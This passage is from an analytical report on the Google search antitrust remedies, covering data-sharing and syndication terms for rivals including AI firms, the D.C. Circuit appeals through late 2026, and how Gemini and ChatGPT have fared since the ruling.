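A rival will need time to turn the data into a good search engine, so Mehta ordered syndication as a temporary "bridge". Google must offer five-year licenses for its ranked web results and for some features, such as maps and images, that it already supplies to other customers. It must also offer search ads, which bring in money while the rival builds its own business. Each license lasts the full five years even if the judgment expires first. DuckDuckGo, a small privacy-focused search engine, had warned that Google could otherwise drag out negotiations until little time remained.

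The plaintiffs wanted Google to supply its results at marginal cost. Mehta refused, because a price that low would discourage other companies from selling search results. Google must instead charge no more than it charges any other customer.

In the first year, a rival can use Google's results for at most 40% of its annual US queries, and it can choose which queries to send. The cap then falls over five years, at a pace the court will set, to keep rivals from building businesses on reselling Google's results. Turley had said that OpenAI aimed to answer 80% of queries from its own index, so the remaining 20% would fit within the initial cap.

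Google also wanted to control how rivals displayed its results. Its usual terms can require a "Powered by Google" label or forbid changes to the order of the links. A chatbot writes an answer from several pages, so such terms could make the results of little use to it. Mehta limited Google to the least restrictive conditions it already gives any customer. But he agreed that companies should not use the results to train language models, and they also cannot pass the results on to other search providers.

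The judgment also limits Google's obligation to answering queries from human users in the US. It excludes "synthetic queries" but does not define the phrase. It is unclear whether the searches a chatbot writes to ground an answer count as human queries. If they don't, the remedy would be much less useful to AI companies.

### How OpenAI would qualify

Only a Qualified Competitor can use these remedies. The plaintiffs' original definition covered companies planning to compete in search or search ads, which might have excluded chatbot makers. Mehta added providers of AI products to the definition and reworded it to require a plan to "compete in or with" the search markets. OpenAI can therefore qualify without turning ChatGPT into a conventional search engine.

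To be certified, OpenAI would have to meet data security standards and agree to regular security and privacy audits. It would also have to show the plaintiffs that it plans to invest and compete, and its work on a search index would be good evidence of that. It must also pose no risk to national security. The plaintiffs decide on certification after consulting the expert committee, and Google can object in court. Once certified, OpenAI should normally receive the index snapshot within 30 days and could sign syndication licenses. It would receive the user data later, after the privacy safeguards were working.

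OpenAI would have to qualify again every year. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to investigate companies only when suspicions arose. Mehta sided with Google because a company might abandon its plans to compete and misuse sensitive data before anyone noticed. He expected established companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft to have no difficulty requalifying.

The group of experts, which the judgment calls the Technical Committee, has five members. The federal government, the Colorado-led states and Google each choose one, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. Google pays for the committee and must let it inspect source code and interview employees. The committee advises on security standards, the syndication cap and the frequency of user-data releases, but the plaintiffs enforce the judgment. Google may challenge any of the committee's recommendations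 in court. Both sides promised to bring only important disputes to Mehta, who wrote that he was "skeptical" of that promise.

### AI-related requests that Mehta refused

The plaintiffs first wanted Google to give up its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. They later asked only that Google give notice of new AI investments. Mehta refused even that, because such investments had no connection with the contracts that broke the law.

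He gave a similar reason for rejecting a proposal to give website publishers more choice over how Google uses their content, including for training AI, and he also considered the proposal too much like regulation. This case concerned how Google kept rival search engines from reaching users. Publishers may have a serious complaint about AI, but a complaint about Google's treatment of websites needed a separate case.

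Mehta also found no legal or factual basis for banning Google from favoring its own products, known as self-preferencing. This leaves a sizable gap in the protection for AI rivals. Google cannot pay Samsung to exclude ChatGPT, but it can build Gemini into Chrome without a distributor's agreement. Microsoft has similarly built Copilot into Bing and its Edge browser. The plaintiffs had never alleged that Chrome's own default was illegal, so Mehta had little basis for regulating what else Google put in Chrome.

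### Progress by December 2026

By its terms, the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. For four years after it expires, the plaintiffs can still sue over violations committed while it was in force.

In May 2026 the parties were still arguing about how certification would work. Google wanted automatic access to all the material from outside companies that the Technical Committee considered in making a recommendation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), dated 29 May, Mehta generally limited Google to the material the committee had relied on. He worried that companies would otherwise hesitate to speak to the committee.

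The business plans of would-be competitors were even more sensitive because they might describe unreleased products. The Colorado-led states wanted to withhold them from Google's outside lawyers unless Mehta reviewed them and ordered disclosure. He allowed access where Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to assess a certification, and left disputes over particular plans for later. The order does not mention any company that had already qualified.

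In the autumn, Google told the court that the federal and state governments were proposing unreasonable measures that went beyond the court's remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. It is uncertain whether any company had received Google's data by December 2026.

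## The appeals and the AI market since the ruling

Investors treated the September 2025 ruling as a victory for Google, and shares in Alphabet, its parent company, rose about 9% the next day. The Justice Department welcomed the remedies but said it was considering whether they went far enough. Google emphasized the competition it faced from AI, while DuckDuckGo's chief executive called the remedies insufficient, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share* (2026). Google appealed on 16 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the department and the states appealed on 3 February.

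### Google's attack on the liability ruling

In its opening brief of 22 May 2026, Google (2026) asks the D.C. Circuit to reverse the whole judgment. It accepts most of Mehta's factual findings but argues that he applied the wrong law to them. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court first asked whether Microsoft had done something other than compete with a better product or price, and only then whether that conduct reasonably appeared capable of helping to preserve the monopoly. Google says Mehta used the second question, the causation test, to decide whether its conduct was improper. On that approach, a monopolist could break the law just by improving its product, because a better product also helps to preserve a monopoly.

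Google maintains that it won its default placements fairly. According to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026), Microsoft offered Apple all of Bing's search advertising revenue for making Bing the default in Safari, but Apple still expected to earn less than it did from Google. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014, saw searches fall as users went elsewhere, and later returned to Google.

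The U.S. Department of Justice replies that such choices prove little, because Google's contracts were already depriving rivals of the data they needed to make a better offer. That is a good answer to the Apple example, but it explains Yahoo's failure less well. Yahoo did have the default, though one small browser would not have brought it much data.

Google also makes arguments that do not depend on AI. It says its browser contracts were not exclusive, because Apple and Mozilla could still promote other search engines. The department answers that the Microsoft decision treated default agreements as exclusive. By Google's count, 28% of US queries go through Safari and Firefox and 19% through Android devices, so if the browser deals were lawful, the Android deals alone would cover too few queries to support the case. Google also objects that Mehta defined the market too narrowly by leaving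 out sites such as Amazon and Expedia, which compete with it for shopping and travel queries.

### The dispute over helping AI companies

If the liability ruling stands, Google would accept a ban on the illegal contract terms, but not data sharing or syndication. It objects that Mehta relied on his confidence that the contracts had mattered instead of measuring their effect. Google argues that a judge who was 80% sure the conduct had captured 5% of the market should order a different remedy from one who was 80% sure it had captured 45%.

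The department, like Mehta, denies that any measurement was necessary, and notes that he devoted five pages to how the contracts had strengthened Google. It also cites a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an order opening the catalog of Google's Play Store to rival app stores. Google had argued in that case, too, that some of its advantage was lawful. Google's percentages do expose a gap in Mehta's reasoning, but to overturn the order on this ground, the D.C. Circuit would probably have to demand more precision from him than it did from the judges in the Microsoft litigation.

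Google separately objects to sharing anything with chatbot makers. It says their products did not exist at the time of the conduct at issue, that Mehta did not place them in the search market, and that they are "succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history". It also tries to distinguish its case from the Microsoft case, in which middleware could help other operating systems compete with Windows. Nobody found that Google had blocked chatbots that could similarly help other search engines.

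The U.S. Department of Justice notes that Google proposed applying the contract restrictions to Gemini and has not explained why the other remedies should exclude AI. It adds that chatbots can help search engines by giving users another way to reach them, as Copilot might for Bing. Chatbots may also take users from Google directly, which the department thinks makes a stronger case for including them in the remedies than there was for including middleware in the Microsoft case. This last argument is the most persuasive. The first is weaker because Google can consistently accept limits on its own contracts while objecting to an order to help its competitors.

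The success of chatbots helps Google's case by suggesting that AI companies do not need Google's data and by supporting Mehta's reason for letting the default payments continue. The Justice Department has to argue that AI companies are strong enough to threaten Google but that Google could still stop them. These claims are compatible because a popular chatbot can still lack a search index and default placement on phones.

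### The cross-appeal over payments

The department wants the D.C. Circuit to set aside Mehta's refusal to ban payments and make him reconsider it under a different legal test. It does not ask for a sale of Chrome, which the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, demands in its press release *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026). State enforcers also want the payments banned, as Law360 reported in October.

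The department relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had unlawfully acquired stock in General Motors. The trial judge had refused to order a full sale of the stock because it would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court ordered the sale. It held that a judge must first identify the remedies that would restore competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing among them.

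The department argues that Mehta considered the hardship a payment ban would cause without first deciding whether his order would restore competition without one. It says he also didn't explain how the order would deal with Apple's incentive to stay out of search, or take away the extra revenue that Google had gained illegally. Mehta relied on a 2010 appeals court decision that balanced a remedy's benefits against the harm it would do, but the department points out that private plaintiffs brought that case, after the government had already obtained a sale of assets.

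This is a serious challenge, because Mehta admitted that the payments might weaken his other remedies. The best answer is probably that du Pont concerned an unlawful acquisition, for which a sale is the obvious cure. It is less obvious that competition in search requires a ban on every payment, including those under nonexclusive contracts.

The department could win on appeal and still not get a complete ban. If Mehta concluded that a partial ban would also restore competition, he could choose whichever did less harm to distributors. If the department loses, Mehta might still revisit the issue, as he has said he is prepared to do. But Google argues that he could change the judgment only if circumstances changed. The department disagrees, and Mehta has left the question open.

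### Where the appeals stand

Google asked Mehta to suspend data sharing and syndication during the appeal, but not the restrictions on its contracts. He refused, calling the request premature because the license terms, the privacy safeguards and the companies that would benefit were still unsettled. Google can ask again once those details are clearer.

In October 2026, Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to give the case priority so it could hear oral argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the argument when the department filed the final version of its brief on 21 October, and it does not appear to have announced a date since. The American Economic Liberties Project expected a hearing in early 2027. Many outsiders have filed briefs, including OpenAI, Microsoft,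 Apple, Samsung and Mozilla.

### Are chatbots weakening Google in search?

Google's search business has kept growing. For the last quarter of 2025, the first full quarter after the ruling, Alphabet reported about $63 billion in revenue from search and related advertising worldwide, 17% more than a year earlier. In August 2026, the American Economic Liberties Project wrote that Google's share of US general search showed no signs of shrinking, although the contract restrictions had been in force since February.

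That share compares Google only with other search engines. If people ask ChatGPT questions they would otherwise have typed into Google or Bing, Google loses queries, but its share of search may not change. Revenue is better evidence of commercial strength, though it can rise while queries fall if advertisers pay more for each click.

Google has also put AI into its own results without obvious harm to its advertising. PPC Land describes a randomized experiment, published in April 2026, with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary links fell by 39.8%, but clicks on ads did not change. The summaries may therefore hurt publishers far more than Google. Similarweb found them on 43.1% of searches in May 2026, while Adthena found them on 18% of US searches in June.

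The best evidence that chatbots could still weaken Google is that their makers are moving into browsers and advertising. OpenAI launched a browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI does not have to outbid Google to be the default in its own browser, but it must persuade people to install it. Google has shown that this is possible. Windows computers come with Edge, which defaults to Bing, yet 80% of searches on them go to Google, largely because people download Chrome.

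Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, two technology policy specialists, argue in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that competition from AI cannot constrain Google's search monopoly. They borrow an analogy from the Federal Trade Commission, in which a town's only supermarket starts selling pet food. The supermarket may face new competition from pet shops, but people still cannot buy their groceries at a pet shop. The analogy is weaker for chatbots, which answer many of the questions people would otherwise type into Google. However, chatbots do not yet seem to have hurt Google's search business.

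### Is Google gaining power in AI?

Gemini has grown much faster than ChatGPT since the hearing, going from 58% of ChatGPT's monthly users to 95%. According to Google's figures from the hearing, Gemini had about 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and ChatGPT had about 600 million. By August 2026, Gemini had 950 million and ChatGPT had 1 billion, according to the American Economic Liberties Project.

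These figures may still exaggerate how close the two are, because someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who asks hundreds. In March 2025, ChatGPT had less than twice as many monthly users as Gemini but more than eight times as many daily queries. The group also puts Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market at nearly 30%, up from 7% in December 2024. The 7% figure matches OpenAI's estimate for the US, but it is unclear whether the later figure measures the same thing.

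Google is less prominent in the market for AI models that businesses pay to build into their own products. That market is concentrated, but Google does not dominate it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Google had 21% of the market's revenue at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had 67%.

Thayer and Ramzanali, also writing in ProMarket, argue that Google's position in AI comes from its search monopoly. Search gave Google the money to hire researchers and buy companies such as DeepMind, as well as the computing power and data to train models. Google has also invested in Anthropic and rents computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can earn money even when people choose a rival's chatbot.

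Google already had most of these advantages in 2024, when Gemini was far behind ChatGPT, so they did not guarantee success, though they probably made it easier to recover from a slow start. Google plausibly caught up by improving its product against strong competitors. But it is also plausible that few other companies could have recovered from being so far behind, and that none could have offered a chatbot to as many existing users as Google has through Search, Chrome and Android. The second explanation is less favorable to Google, but neither makes it a monopolist in AI yet.

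### Apple's choice of Gemini

The most important distribution deal since the ruling came on 12 January 2026, when Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple confirmed the arrangement at its developer conference on 8 June. Thayer and Ramzanali think Google is repeating its old tactic with the same partner in a new market.

Apple pays Google for Gemini as a component of its own product, whereas Google pays Apple to send it searches. The American Economic Liberties Project puts the price of the Gemini deal at $1 billion. A search default also gives Google a record of what people typed and clicked, which a license to use Gemini need not do.

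The group argues that the two deals should be considered together, because Google's far larger payments to Apple for search in effect subsidize Apple's use of Gemini. The most recent public figure for those payments is the 2022 estimate of $20 billion. There is no public evidence that either deal depended on the other, though payments of that size could make Apple more willing to choose Google for other things.

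Google's payments to make Gemini the default assistant on Samsung's Galaxy phones more closely resemble its search deals. The payments began before the ruling, which allows them to continue if they are not exclusive.

The evidence so far is mixed for Mehta's hope that AI companies could compete with Google for distribution. OpenAI reached Apple's devices first, but Apple chose Google's model for Siri itself. Mehta had feared that Google might outbid rivals for distribution, but in this deal Apple was paying Google. In search, no large distributor is known to have replaced Google as its default. Google says its current search agreement with Apple runs through 2026, so the next one will be a better test of whether shorter contracts give rivals a real chance to compete.

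### How much did the ruling change?

The ruling probably had little to do with Gemini's growth. No company is known to have received Google's data, and Google did not need the court's permission to use Gemini in Search and Chrome. Apple agreed to buy Google's technology for Siri after Mehta refused to ban payments, but the ban the plaintiffs wanted would not have prevented that agreement, because it was meant to stop Google from paying distributors.

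Critics can still argue that the ruling mattered indirectly. If Google's search payments had ended, Apple would have had less reason to preserve its relationship with Google and might have looked harder for another AI partner. A ban that covered AI products could also have stopped the payments to Samsung. These conjectures are reasonable, but Apple might equally have chosen Gemini because it suited Siri best.

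The American Economic Liberties Project also argues that Google's steady search share shows that contract restrictions are not enough. Six months is too short to show this. Many distributors will not yet have had a reason to reconsider their defaults, and Mehta expected data sharing to take years to have much effect. ChatGPT's success is not evidence in the ruling's favor either, because it was already growing quickly before the court ordered anything.

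### The advertising technology case

In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, which helps websites sell advertising space. She instead ordered Google to open the business to more competition. The Justice Department praised the order but did not rule out appealing her refusal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

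On 19 September 2025, 17 days after Mehta's ruling, Google endorsed his standard for remedies in a filing in Judge Brinkema's advertising technology case. Under that standard, a more severe remedy requires stronger evidence of causation. The U.S. Department of Justice now cites the filing against Google in the search appeal. But Mehta's decision did not bind Brinkema, and some of his reasoning fits her case poorly. He stressed that Google had built Chrome itself, whereas its advertising technology business grew partly from its purchase of DoubleClick in 2008.

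Observers told Law360 that Brinkema's decision underscored the legal and practical difficulties of breaking up technology companies. That explanation does not involve AI, but she may still have relied on Mehta's ruling or given AI some weight. The similar outcome alone does not show that she did. The third recent failure to break up a technology company, the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, is even weaker evidence of Mehta's influence on remedies, because the commission lost before the judge had to choose one. The government's monopoly cases against Amazon and Apple have not yet gone to trial.
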